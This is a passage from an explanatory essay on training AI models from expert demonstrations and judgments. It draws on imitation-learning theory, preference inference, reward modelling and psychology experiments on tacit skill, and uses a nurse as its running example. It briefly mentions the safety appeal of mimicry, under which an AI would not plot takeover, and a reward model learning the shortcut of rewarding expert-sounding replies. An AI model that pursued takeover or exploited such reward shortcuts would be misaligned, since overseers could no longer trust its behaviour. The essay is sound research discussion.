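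Suppose an expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each wrong lever 2.5% of the time, and the signal is right 60% of the time. The learner pulls lever A at random, and the signal marks the pull as wrong. The learner treats its own pull as if an expert had made it, and an expert would be 0.9 / 0.025 = 36 times as likely to pull A if A were correct as if B were. The bad signal is only 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3 as likely if A is correct as if B is, so the learner puts the odds at 36 × 2/3 = 24 to 1 in favor of A over B. The odds should be 2 to 3, because the learner's own guess was no evidence. It is likely to pull A again, and the second pull makes it even more confident. In the cases where this happened in the experiment, the learner was still right only one time in five after 2,000 steps, no better than chance.

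A model could make the same mistake on the ward. Suppose the nurse is blunt only with patients who have told her they prefer it. A model that happens to begin bluntly might treat its own opening as evidence that the patient prefers bluntness, and continue to be blunt.

Swamy and colleagues proved that learners can avoid this trap by practicing in the task itself, with or without an expert to consult. Through practice, they learn that their own early guesses are not evidence about the hidden fact. They can eventually match the expert if what happens gradually reveals the hidden fact and they can recover from early mistakes. If the signal in the lever game is right exactly half the time, it contains no information, so no method works.

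Whether the learner can fill the gap depends on the task. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns, while the learner's data contain only images. The learner may manage without the sound if it can see the cars that matter. For tasks with a single decision, *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact test of whether the demonstrations, together with a diagram of what affects what in the task, are enough for successful imitation. When the test fails, numerical facts about the expert's behavior sometimes still make imitation possible.

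Some influences are hidden from the expert too. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats these separately because they mislead the learner differently. Stuffy air might make patients irritable and the nurse curt without anyone noticing the cause. A model trained on her conversations could then learn to answer irritable patients curtly. Better records of what the nurse noticed would not correct this, because she did not notice the stuffy air.

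### Copying someone with different abilities

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by Paul Christiano, considers an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its appeal for safety is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do, so it would not plot to take over the world unless the user would. Christiano did not think the user having information the system lacks was a serious problem, because the system can predict the user's behavior from whatever its own sensors detect. The lever game shows that this prediction is harder than it sounds once the system's own actions become part of its evidence.

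Christiano's main objection is about abilities. Suppose a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot can stack them too, but needs 10 seconds. It can also knock them over just as she does.

Under many natural definitions of imitation, the robot imitates her best by failing every time. It can't produce a 3-second success, and she never produces a 10-second one, so their behavior matches only when both fail. If the robot fails with probability q, this happens with probability 0.05q, which is highest when q = 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the robot's behavior differs from hers, is also lowest when the robot always fails. It is then log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.3 bits, but it is infinite if the robot ever does something she never does, such as stacking slowly. The user wants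 slow, successful stacking, which none of her examples show.

A similar problem arises with the nurse, who rarely asks patients where they hurt because she can see it. A model that can't see the patient ought to ask, but it wouldn't if it imitated her closely.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) separates the error that comes from having too few examples from the error that comes from being unable to act as the expert does. Neither a better algorithm nor more computation can reduce the second kind. Christiano suggests that the robot maximize something instead. It could pursue the goal that the demonstrations seem to aim at, or try to earn a high score from someone who rates how well it reproduces the intended behavior. The rating requires a judge, whereas working out the goal seems at first to require only demonstrations.

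### Goals and mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a person's goal from demonstrations, which requires separating what she wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone is not enough to do this.

They describe a person in two parts. The reward function R represents what she wants. The planner p turns what she wants into behavior, and it includes all her biases and lapses. Her behavior is then

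π = p(R).

The developer observes only π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behavior π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R. To prove this, it is enough to choose a planner that produces π no matter what the person wants.

Suppose the nurse comforts a patient but, at the end of a long shift, leaves his call button out of reach. Each of these explanations fits everything she did:

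- She wants nothing in particular, and this is simply how she behaves.
- She wants to do exactly what she did, including moving the button out of reach, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to do anything but what she did, and she always picks the worst action by her own standards.

Most people would say that she wanted to look after him and forgot the button. But watching her longer would not rule out the other three explanations, because the theorem already assumes the developer knows what she would do in every situation.

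Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any complete explanation must be at least about as long as a description of her behavior, since it has to reproduce that behavior. The three odd explanations add only a line or two of code to that description. The sensible explanation is probably longer, since it must also specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. For example, psychologists have found that an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include such details. This part of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann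 call it a conjecture. They do prove that reversing both the goal and the planner in the sensible explanation gives another of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite of what she really wants.

None of this affects plain copying, which doesn't require the developer to know what the nurse wants. A model that copied her would leave the button out of reach about as often as she does. If her lapses were random, a model that always did what she usually does would make fewer of them, which is one reason statistical models of experts can outperform the experts. But a developer who wants the model to do something she never did, like the robot stacking slowly, has to decide what she was trying to achieve.

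Armstrong and Mindermann think a few modest assumptions about people may be enough. People regularly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human judges too, they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. For example, a developer might assume that the nurse usually does better than chance at getting what she wants, and that she makes more mistakes when she is tired. The first assumption rules out the explanation that she always picks the worst action. The second counts against the explanation that she never makes a mistake, at least if she leaves the button out of reach mainly on long shifts.

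The assumptions have to be right, though. People's mistakes are often systematic, but a common assumption is that people choose better actions more often and err at random. If the nurse forgets to press the button at the end of every shift, a developer who makes this assumption may conclude that she skips it on purpose.

She could also look at a recording and say, "I forgot." Her statement is also behavior, so the developer has to assume that she means it, but that assumes much less than a theory of all her mistakes would. She can also say that she forgot without being able to explain how she comforts people.

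### Learning a judge first

Developers can also train a language model on human choices directly, without a reward model. Training a reward model first usually works better, even though it can't contain more information about what people want than the choices do. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

They first proved that the two routes give the same result under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the language model can represent the same range of preferences and training finds the best fit exactly. They then compared the routes on a summarization task, using the same data and training method for both. On the longer route, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the longer route's win rate was 10 to 12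 points higher.

Their explanation is that judging well is often simpler to learn than performing well. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without going through a wall, while someone walking the maze has to know which way to turn at every junction. A learner that starts with a simple judge can therefore ignore any behavior that no simple judge would rank first, while a learner that fits the data directly has to search through those behaviors too.

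If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than doing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with summaries of only two words, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and the longer route improved the win rate by only about 1%. They then scored ordinary summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a summary written by a person. Judging by that standard requires the person's summary, which a model could then copy out as its answer, and the longer route brought no improvement. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out the best summary nearly as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

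These experiments used choices between outputs, but Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues proved a result of this kind. Suppose there are 10 questions with 5 correct answers each, and on each question a demonstrator picks evenly among her favorite correct answers. Each question has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible sets of favorites, so there are 31¹⁰, or about 800 trillion, possible demonstrators. All of them agree on what is correct. A learner that tries to match one demonstrator has to work out her favorites, although any correct answer would do.

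Joshi and colleagues show that the standard way of fitting examples, which makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, can fail in this kind of setting. They give another method, which needs a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible standards of correctness, so squaring the number of standards only doubles the number of examples. Nobody has to score an answer or state the standard, but the correct standard must be among those the learner considers.

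If the standard for a good reply to a dying patient is fairly simple, a learner might therefore infer it from the nurse's replies and do better than one that copies them directly, even though the nurse can neither state the standard nor apply it to other people's work. McDowell's argument that no set of rules captures kindness gives some reason to doubt that the standard is simple. If it is as complicated as the conduct, the learner should have no advantage, as happened with two-word summaries. If it is more complicated, direct copying may well be better, but Swamy and colleagues did not test such a case.

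A simple judge can also be wrong. A reward model will learn a bias like the nurse's preference for warm-sounding replies especially quickly because the bias is simple. A judge trained on demonstrations can take the shortcut of rewarding whatever sounds like the expert. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) designed their training data to reduce this risk in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

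## Laboratory experiments on performing and explaining

When the nurse says she can't explain what she did, nobody can tell how much she is leaving out, because nobody has a complete explanation to compare with hers. Psychologists avoided this problem by inventing tasks with rules they wrote themselves. They could let people practice a task, ask how they did it, and check the answers against the rules.

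### Running a sugar factory

One of these tasks is a simulated sugar factory, which Berry and Broadbent (1984) used in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. In each round, the player chooses how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200, and then sees how much sugar the factory has produced. The goal is to keep output at 9,000 tons. Dienes and Fahey give the hidden rule in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*:

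Pₙ = 2Wₙ − Pₙ₋₁ + N

Here Wₙ is the number of workers in hundreds, Pₙ is the new output in thousands of tons, Pₙ₋₁ is the previous round's output, and N is randomly −1, 0 or 1. Output always stays between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. Because of the random term, anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons counts as a hit.

The minus sign makes the factory hard to control. The more sugar it made last time, the less it makes this time with the same number of workers. The best strategy is to hire a number halfway between the last output and the target. The table compares this strategy, rounded to whole hundreds of workers, with always hiring 900. Both calculations start with an output of 6,000 tons and leave out the random part.

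| Round | Always 900 workers | About halfway between last output and target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 9 − 6 = 12 | 2 × 8 − 6 = 10 |
| 2 | 2 × 9 − 12 = 6 | 2 × 9 − 10 = 8 |
| 3 | 2 × 9 − 6 = 12 | 2 × 9 − 8 = 10 |

The first player swings between 12,000 and 6,000 tons and never scores a hit, while the second scores one every time.

Practice made Berry and Broadbent's players better at controlling the factory, but no better at answering written questions about it. For example, players might be asked what would happen if they hired 900 workers after 600 had just produced 6,000 tons. Instruction in how the system worked improved people's answers but not their control, much as Ryle's chess pupil could recite every maxim and still play badly. Thinking aloud by itself had no effect on either. But people who received the instruction and also thought aloud controlled the system better, perhaps because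 talking made them apply what they had just learned.

The experimenters also asked players to write down how they had played. Many protested that they were "unable to put it into words", according to Dienes and Berry's (1997) review *Implicit learning*. Others wrote only that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the output.

People who controlled the system better tended to do worse on the questions. Across ten groups, the correlation between the two scores averaged −0.31. Broadbent and his colleagues came to think that people have two ways of learning, one deliberate and easy to report, the other passive and hard to report. They thought each could interfere with the other.

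### What players could tell other people

A player might give excellent advice about running the factory even if she cannot answer questions about it, such as how much 900 workers would produce. Stanley and colleagues tested players' advice in 1989. After every ten rounds, their players wrote complete instructions for the task, and other people tried to follow them.

According to Dienes and Berry, a player who suddenly improved could not write instructions that helped other people until about four blocks, or some 40 rounds, later. Players could therefore explain part of what they knew, but only well after they could use it. In a similar study, McGeorge and Burton turned players' instructions into computer programs where possible. Only about a third of the players had described a method that performed at least as well as they had.

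Stanley and colleagues found, however, that giving players a simple rule of thumb for choosing their next move clearly improved their control of the system. Berry and Broadbent had instead taught players the system's principles and left them to work out how to apply them.

Other experiments found a similar gap between judging and explaining. In a 1991 study by Dienes, Broadbent and Berry, people spent ten minutes with strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules. They then judged whether new strings followed the same rules and were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Afterwards they described how they had decided. The researchers judged the strings using only those descriptions and were right 53% of the time. In a later study, people did substantially better than chance even when they believed they were guessing.

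### Remembered cases instead of a rule

Broadbent suggested in 1986 that players might be building up a mental table of what had worked in each situation, rather than learning the factory's rule. A player might remember that after an output of 7,000 tons, 800 workers brought it back to 9,000. She can use that memory without knowing why it works, but she can't use it to work out what 300 workers would have done.

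Later experiments supported this. Marescaux, Luc and Karnas gave players a recent workforce and output and asked how many workers they would hire next. Players did better when the situation came from their own earlier rounds than when the experimenters had made it up. Dienes and Fahey found that 20 players chose well for 26% of the outputs they had seen in training, compared with 7% of the others. They also asked players which outputs they remembered seeing. Players were not measurably more likely to choose well for outputs they recognized, so they could apparently use a memory without knowing they had it.

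If players store cases, they cannot state the rule because they never learned one. This would also explain why practice and instruction had such different effects, since players get cases from practice but principles from instruction.

Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) used the same idea to explain the negative correlation in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*. The factory has 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces, or 144 combinations. A player who quickly brings output to 9,000 tons and holds it there sees the same few combinations repeatedly, while one who keeps missing the target sees many more. On a later questionnaire item about what 500 workers would produce after an output of 3,000 tons, the poor player may remember that the answer was about 7,000, but the good player has never seen that combination.

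Buchner and colleagues tested this on 38 students, who played two blocks of 30 rounds. In the second block, students who saw more combinations hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students got 56% of questions right when they had seen the combination and 39% when they had not. The correlation between hitting the target and answering correctly was only −0.10, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers then set aside 10 students who had mostly done well on both measures or badly on both, and among the other 28 the correlation was −0.73. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had sorted the students by those same two scores. But they had not sorted them by the number of combinations seen, and its correlations with both scores also became stronger.

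The results of a second experiment partly contradicted what Buchner and colleagues expected. They predicted that students who got a new target in every block would answer more questions, because the changing targets forced them to see more combinations. Those students answered fewer, perhaps because they had seen too many combinations to remember. Wide experience therefore does not guarantee good answers, but we still don't need two competing kinds of learning to explain why good players sometimes know less about the factory. The nurse, who seldom makes a patient angry, may have a similar gap in knowledge.

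Buchner and colleagues also showed that a respectable score may require very little knowledge, so some players may have had little to explain. Five of their students said it was important to keep the workforce at about 900. In a simulation, a player who always hired exactly 900 workers hit the target in about 10 of 30 rounds on average, while a typical student hit it in about 9 in the second block. This strategy can work because the rule includes a random component. One or two random changes can turn a swing between 12,000 and 6,000 tons into one between 10,000 and 8,000, where every round is a hit.

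### Learning by watching

In 1991, Dianne Berry tested whether people could learn by watching what players may be unable to describe. Watching someone else run the sugar factory did not improve people's performance when they ran it themselves. Watching also did not help in a companion task, in which the player tries to make a computer character friendly by choosing how friendly to be toward it.

Watching did help in an easier version of the companion task, where the character's mood depended on what the player had just done, and people could also describe that rule accurately. In a harder version, the character responded to the move before the player's latest one. Telling people to look for the rule improved their performance in the easier version but worsened it in the harder one.

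In these tasks, people who watched a player did not learn from the examples what the player could not explain. They had to practice for themselves. This may not be true of a machine, which can record every output and every choice that followed it and copy the player's table exactly. But the results are a reason not to assume that a skill that is hard to explain must be easy to teach by example.

### Did the tests ask the right questions?

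Shanks and St. John (1994) argued in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* that no experiment had shown people learning something without being aware of it. When people can't report the rule behind a task, they wrote, it is often because they have learned particular examples or fragments of examples rather than the rule. Marescaux (1997) reached a similar conclusion about the sugar factory task in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, finding little evidence that skill at the task was as separate from the ability to explain it as earlier researchers had proposed.

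Dienes and Berry agreed that a suitable test could reveal what players knew, but they thought players might still not know that they knew it. For example, people can judge letter strings correctly while believing they are guessing.

In a suitable test, however, the researcher usually describes a situation and asks the player what she would do. If she answers "800 workers", a psychologist may call her knowledge explicit because she could access it when asked. For someone trying to teach a machine, her answer is a demonstration, since it gives the right move in one case without a reason for it.

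In 2014, Newell and Shanks extended the criticism to research on decisions in general in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. They set four requirements for any test of what people are aware of:

- Things that don't affect the behavior, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should not affect the answers.
- The questions should be about the information people actually used.
- They should come during the task or right after it.
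- They should offer the same reminders that the task itself offers.

Many famous results fail at least one of these. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to take the one on the right. Asked why, they mentioned quality and denied that position had influenced them. Psychologists have often cited this as proof that people don't know their own reasons, but Newell and Shanks offer another explanation. If a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair that seems no worse than the last, she will end up with the one on the right, and quality will be her true reason. To show that she lacked insight, the researchers would have had to ask whether she was comparing the pairs one by one.

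When researchers asked better questions, people often turned out to know more. Lagnado and colleagues had people learn to make predictions from several clues, and asked them on every trial how much they had relied on each clue. The ratings closely matched the weights the researchers calculated from people's predictions. Giving reasons during a task can sometimes make people's choices worse, but asking for these ratings did not change their accuracy.

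Many researchers replied, and Shanks and Newell answered them in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*. Sher and Winkielman agreed that many tests of awareness were poor, and suggested that researchers who hope to discover unconscious knowledge have an incentive to use weak tests, which are likely to find no awareness. But they thought it natural that people can report only part of what goes on in their minds, and challenged Newell and Shanks to describe a mind in which what a person knows and what they can report could never differ. Shanks and Newell declined to try. They granted that the two can differ in theory, but maintained that they are linked far more closely than many psychologists had assumed.

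In *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014) also defended unconscious processes. They argued that a person's report can be correct without describing what guided her at the time, because she may have worked it out afterwards. Shanks and Newell agreed that this is difficult to rule out. They conceded more to McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), who in *Why decision making may not require awareness* cited experiments in which people who could state a rule for sorting items behaved quite differently from people who could not. Shanks and Newell called this "impressive evidence for unconscious influences", though they wanted to see it repeated with questions asked during the task.

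Newell and Shanks make the stronger case about many of the older experiments, including the sugar factory questionnaire, which asked players to predict outputs when they may only have remembered what worked. But a developer who wants to teach a model needs to know whether the nurse's words would enable someone else to do what she does. That is a different question, because her words may not be enough even if she is aware of everything that guides her. A sugar factory player, for example, might consciously remember a dozen cases that went well but never think to write them down as instructions.

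### Advice from the best players

If people can perform a skill well without being able to explain it well, the best performers may not be the people to ask for advice. In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) studied this with 8,693 participants. Their main task was Word Scramble, in which players have 60 seconds to make as many words as they can from a board of letters.

In the first study, more than 1,100 people played the game and then said whose advice they would like. They strongly preferred the best performers. In the second, 100 advisors played six rounds, wrote advice for future players and rated it. The best performers thought they had given the best advice. The researchers then had 2,085 new players play one round, gave some of them advice from a randomly chosen advisor, and had everyone play five more rounds.

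The advised players improved, but advice from the best performers helped them no more than advice from anyone else, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*. A study with darts had similar results. Players still believed that the top performers' advice had helped them more, though they knew nothing about who had written it.

To find out why, two assistants who did not know the study's purpose rated the advice on seven features, including how clearly it was written, how easy it was to act on and how many suggestions it contained. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was. The best performers had written more suggestions, but the number of suggestions was unrelated to how much the advice helped.

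Levari and colleagues suggest several reasons why the best performers gave no better advice. Talent and long practice may let people act without thinking about the basics, so a gifted baseball player might not think to tell a beginner about balance and grip. Good performers may also be poor communicators, or offer more suggestions than anyone can use. The reason may be simpler in Word Scramble, where a large vocabulary presumably helps a great deal and nobody can pass one on in a note.

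The results suggest caution about written criteria, because a developer who asks the most skilled nurse for a rubric may get a longer one than her colleagues would write and mistake its length for quality. It would be better to test several people's rubrics and compare the replies they lead to. However, the advisors in these studies were ordinary players, and the best of a hundred people at a word game may have little in common with a nurse who has 20 years of experience on a ward.

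### Years of practice

Most players of the sugar factory had only 60 to 80 rounds. Their progress over those rounds suggests that people with long experience might explain themselves better. Stanley's players eventually wrote useful instructions. In a 1990 study by Squire and Frambach, patients with amnesia did as well as other people at controlling the factory in the first session but fell behind in the second. Squire and Frambach thought the people without amnesia had begun to build knowledge they could state. If this continued for years, the nurse should be able to explain a great deal.

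Long practice might also have the opposite effect, making a skill harder to explain. Practicing surgeons leave out steps when they describe an operation, and a gifted baseball player no longer thinks about his grip. Shanks and Newell doubt that practiced skills become entirely unconscious. They cite research in which people had surprisingly accurate knowledge of the cues they used to catch a ball. But they also say that a pianist does not decide to play each note, so their argument that decisions are conscious may not apply to the parts of a skill that have become habits.

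The factory also follows a one-line rule that a clever player could find. If McDowell is right about kindness, the nurse has no such rule to find, however long she practices. But she has spent years talking about patients with colleagues who share her vocabulary, while the players had to describe an unfamiliar machine on their own.

Some researchers have tested working experts by showing them many cases, calculating how much weight each piece of information had in their verdicts, and comparing these weights with the ones the experts say they use. Newell and Shanks report that among 13 stockbrokers the correlation between the two was only 0.34. But stating weights as numbers is an odd way to explain a judgment, and the two sets of weights can differ even when an expert's explanation is true. A doctor may check body weight in some patients and blood pressure in others, since the two usually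 go together, and truthfully say that both are important. If the researchers invent patients in whom the two are unrelated, the calculation will show that the doctor relied only moderately on each.

Experts do better when they only have to recognize their own way of judging. Harries and colleagues asked doctors to decide whether to prescribe a drug to each of 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 charts of calculated weights, including her own, and picked the three that seemed most like her. Doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

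In two earlier studies by Reilly and Doherty, people were also good at recognizing their own weights, but the calculated weights almost always predicted their new judgments better than the stated ones did. This may be partly because people state their weights once, while the calculation uses every judgment they have made. Ikomi and Guion instead used structured interviews to ask 19 flight instructors how they made their judgments. For 12 of them, their descriptions predicted the judgments better than the calculated weights did.

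## Laboratory experiments on performing and judging

The nurse may be able to choose well between a model's replies even if she cannot explain her own. Psychologists have studied the link between performing and judging in sport, where anyone can check a judgment by seeing whether the ball went in.

### Players, coaches and journalists

Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, showed clips of a professional's free throws to 30 men. Ten played in Italy's professional league. Another ten were five coaches and five sports journalists, who watched basketball for about as many hours a week as the players trained. The other ten were students who had never played. Half of the shots went in. Each clip stopped at one of ten points between 0.4 and 1.6 seconds into the shot, and the viewer pressed a key for "in", "out" or "I don't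 know". The ball left the shooter's hand after about 0.8 seconds, so in the shorter clips viewers had to judge from the shooter's movements alone.

| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct among "in" and "out" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Students | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The coaches and journalists were not measurably more accurate than the students, and they gave wrong answers more than four times as often as the players. The players also needed to see less of the clip. Their correct answers outnumbered their "don't knows" from 0.57 seconds on, while the students' did so only when the ball was leaving the shooter's hand.

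Of the joint angles the researchers measured, only the little finger's differed between hits and misses at release. In a second experiment, they stimulated viewers' brains with a magnetic pulse and recorded the response in a muscle that moves the little finger. When the clip ended at release, this muscle responded more strongly to misses than to hits in players, but not in the other groups. Aglioti and colleagues concluded that players judge a shot partly by simulating it in their own motor system. Something similar may happen when the nurse reads a reply and imagines saying it.

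However, each group had only ten people, and the coaches had themselves played until about nine years earlier on average. If playing improves people's ability to predict shots, either the benefit fades or the journalists' results hid it. Li and Feng's *The effects of sport expertise and shot results* (2020), a study of 88 men, only partly confirmed the finding. Its college and recreational players predicted free throws better than non-athletes only once the ball was falling toward the basket. The ability to judge a shot from the shooter's body may therefore be limited to professionals, or the smaller study may have exaggerated it. Predicting whether a ball will go in is also only a small part of judging how someone plays, and a coach who cannot do it may still see why a player keeps missing.

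Players can judge their own shots too. Junge-Bornholt, Wachsmann and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome prediction abilities of basketball players shooting free throws*, had 19 experienced players take 500 free throws each. On every second throw, goggles blocked the player's view as the ball left the hand, headphones played noise, and the player had to say "hit" or "miss". The players did better than chance. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, shooters predicted their own throws better than other players who were watching did. Someone doing a task seems to have information that a skilled observer lacks.

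But the players called "hit" too often. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* cites a study in which expert players judged their own misses less accurately than novices did. A bias toward saying "hit" can produce this result by itself. A player who says "hit" 90% of the time, regardless of the outcome, will be right about 90% of his hits and only 10% of his misses. If experts in other fields share this bias, a developer shouldn't rely on them to pick out the failures among their own demonstrations.

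### The same case twice

No visible result, such as a ball going into a basket, shows whether a verdict on the nurse's reply is right. But researchers can show an expert the same case twice and see whether her verdicts match. If they differ, at least one is wrong. Different tastes might explain why the two conference committees disagreed about the same papers, but they can't explain why one person changes her verdict on an identical case.

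Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 expert judges a year for four years. Each panel of four received 30 wines, with three samples from the same bottle hidden among them. Only about 10% of the judges scored all three samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, similar to the conference reviewers who could identify poor papers but not good ones.

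Medical experts also disagree with themselves, especially about borderline cases. For *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists from eight US states examined 60 breast specimens under the microscope, then examined the same slides again at least nine months later. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that pathologists repeat their own earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, but for only 53% of benign samples with abnormal-looking cells.

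A fixed standard may help people judge more consistently. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course in which 751 pathologists learned to judge whether the level of a protein in a tumor was above a set cutoff. When they scored samples on two different days, they repeated their own verdict 95.9% of the time with a cutoff of 1% and 91.4% of the time with a cutoff of 50%. By chance, they would have done so about 68% and 50% of the time. The written cutoff may not fully explain this consistency, because the pathologists had just been trained and some may have remembered their first answers. Their task was also easier than choosing among several diagnoses.

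### A model that beats the expert it copies

A model of an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert because the expert is inconsistent. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) analyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against those diagnoses.

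For each clinician, Goldberg calculated the weights that best predicted the clinician's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the true diagnoses. Each model was just a weighted sum, yet 86% of the models were more accurate than the clinician they imitated. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had 0.31. Even when he built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72% were more accurate than the clinician.

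A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a clinician's rating of how ill a patient is usually equals the patient's score on a test, but her mood moves it up or down by 2 points at random. She then rates a patient who scores 4 as either 2 or 6, and a patient who scores 6 as either 4 or 8. Four combinations are equally likely:

| Her rating of the patient who scores 4 | Her rating of the patient who scores 6 | Whom she considers more ill |
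|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | The patient who scores 6 |
| 2 | 8 | The patient who scores 6 |
| 6 | 4 | The patient who scores 4 |
| 6 | 8 | The patient who scores 6 |

One time in four, her mood reverses the order she would normally put them in. A developer with hundreds of her ratings can average them. Her ratings of patients who score 4 average 4, and her ratings of patients who score 6 average 6, so a model that uses these averages always puts the second patient higher. If the patient with the higher score really is more ill in 80% of such pairs, the model is right 80% of the time. The clinician is right only

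0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%

of the time, although the model learned everything it knows from her.

Averaging also has a cost, because a weighted sum leaves out anything the clinician knows that does not fit into one, such as a combination of scores that means more than its parts. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects. In simplified form, it is

r(clinician) = r(model) × R + N.

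Here r is the correlation with the true diagnosis, R is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the model's, and N is what the clinician gains from patterns the model misses. For the typical clinician, this gives

0.31 × 0.77 + 0.045 ≈ 0.28.

N is above zero, so the clinicians had some useful knowledge that the models lacked. But departing from their usual weights lowered their accuracy by about 0.07, more than this knowledge raised it.

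The result could easily go the other way for the nurse. Goldberg's data had already reduced each patient to 11 numbers, which suits a weighted sum. If McDowell is right about kindness, no short list of features would capture what the nurse responds to in a conversation, and N could be large. A reward model can learn much more complicated patterns than Goldberg's models could, so it might keep more of her knowledge while still averaging out the effects of her moods.

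It would also keep her biases, such as a preference for warm-sounding replies, because averaging removes only random variation. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) gave another reason for caution about Goldberg's result. It reported that even weighted sums with random weights could outperform real judges, provided that each score counted in the right direction. Goldberg's models may therefore have outperformed the clinicians mainly because almost any sensible formula, applied consistently, does well at this kind of task, and less because they captured each clinician's particular wisdom.

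Developers can also reduce noise by averaging ratings from more people. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, the correlation with the diagnoses rose to 0.35. A model of this average did slightly worse, at 0.33, presumably because there was little noise left to remove and the model still missed some of what the clinicians knew. A simple formula that earlier research had derived from known diagnoses did better than any of the clinicians, at 0.44. When developers can find out what happened to patients, they may learn more from that than from anyone's ratings.

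### When to trust an expert's intuition

Basketball players judge shots well and wine judges contradict themselves, so a developer needs some way to tell in advance which experts to trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Gary Klein had spent his studying people such as fire commanders, whose intuition often succeeds. They expected to disagree when they wrote about the question together. Instead, Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions that intuition must meet to be trustworthy:

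- The expert's surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable clues about what will happen.
- The expert must have had a real chance to learn those clues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Free throws meet both conditions. Long-term political forecasts fail the first. Kahneman and Klein mention a study in which experts predicted distant political events no better than people who merely read newspapers. They also cite an earlier review that found real expertise in livestock judges, chess masters and test pilots, but not in stockbrokers or clinical psychologists.

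People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he gave them the disease, which seemed to confirm his intuition.

Nurses appeared on both of the review's lists because they showed expertise in some of their work but not all of it. Kahneman and Klein think this is normal. A financial analyst may be good at predicting whether a company will do well but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Success at one task easily makes such experts overconfident about the other.

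This matters for a nurse who moves from caring for patients to rating pairs of replies at a desk, where no patient reacts to her choices. She may rate hundreds of pairs without ever learning that she was wrong. Her years on the ward give her a good start but don't guarantee that she can do the new task, and rating more pairs won't improve her judgment unless somebody shows her how real patients responded.

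Asking the nurse how sure she is may not help much either. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because an intuition feels the same whether it comes from long experience or from a misleading shortcut. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt that he understood each officer candidate he interviewed, and he still felt this after statistics showed that his assessments had almost no value. A developer would be safer looking at what feedback the nurse has had on the particular kind of reply she is judging.

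### Does giving reasons improve a judgment?

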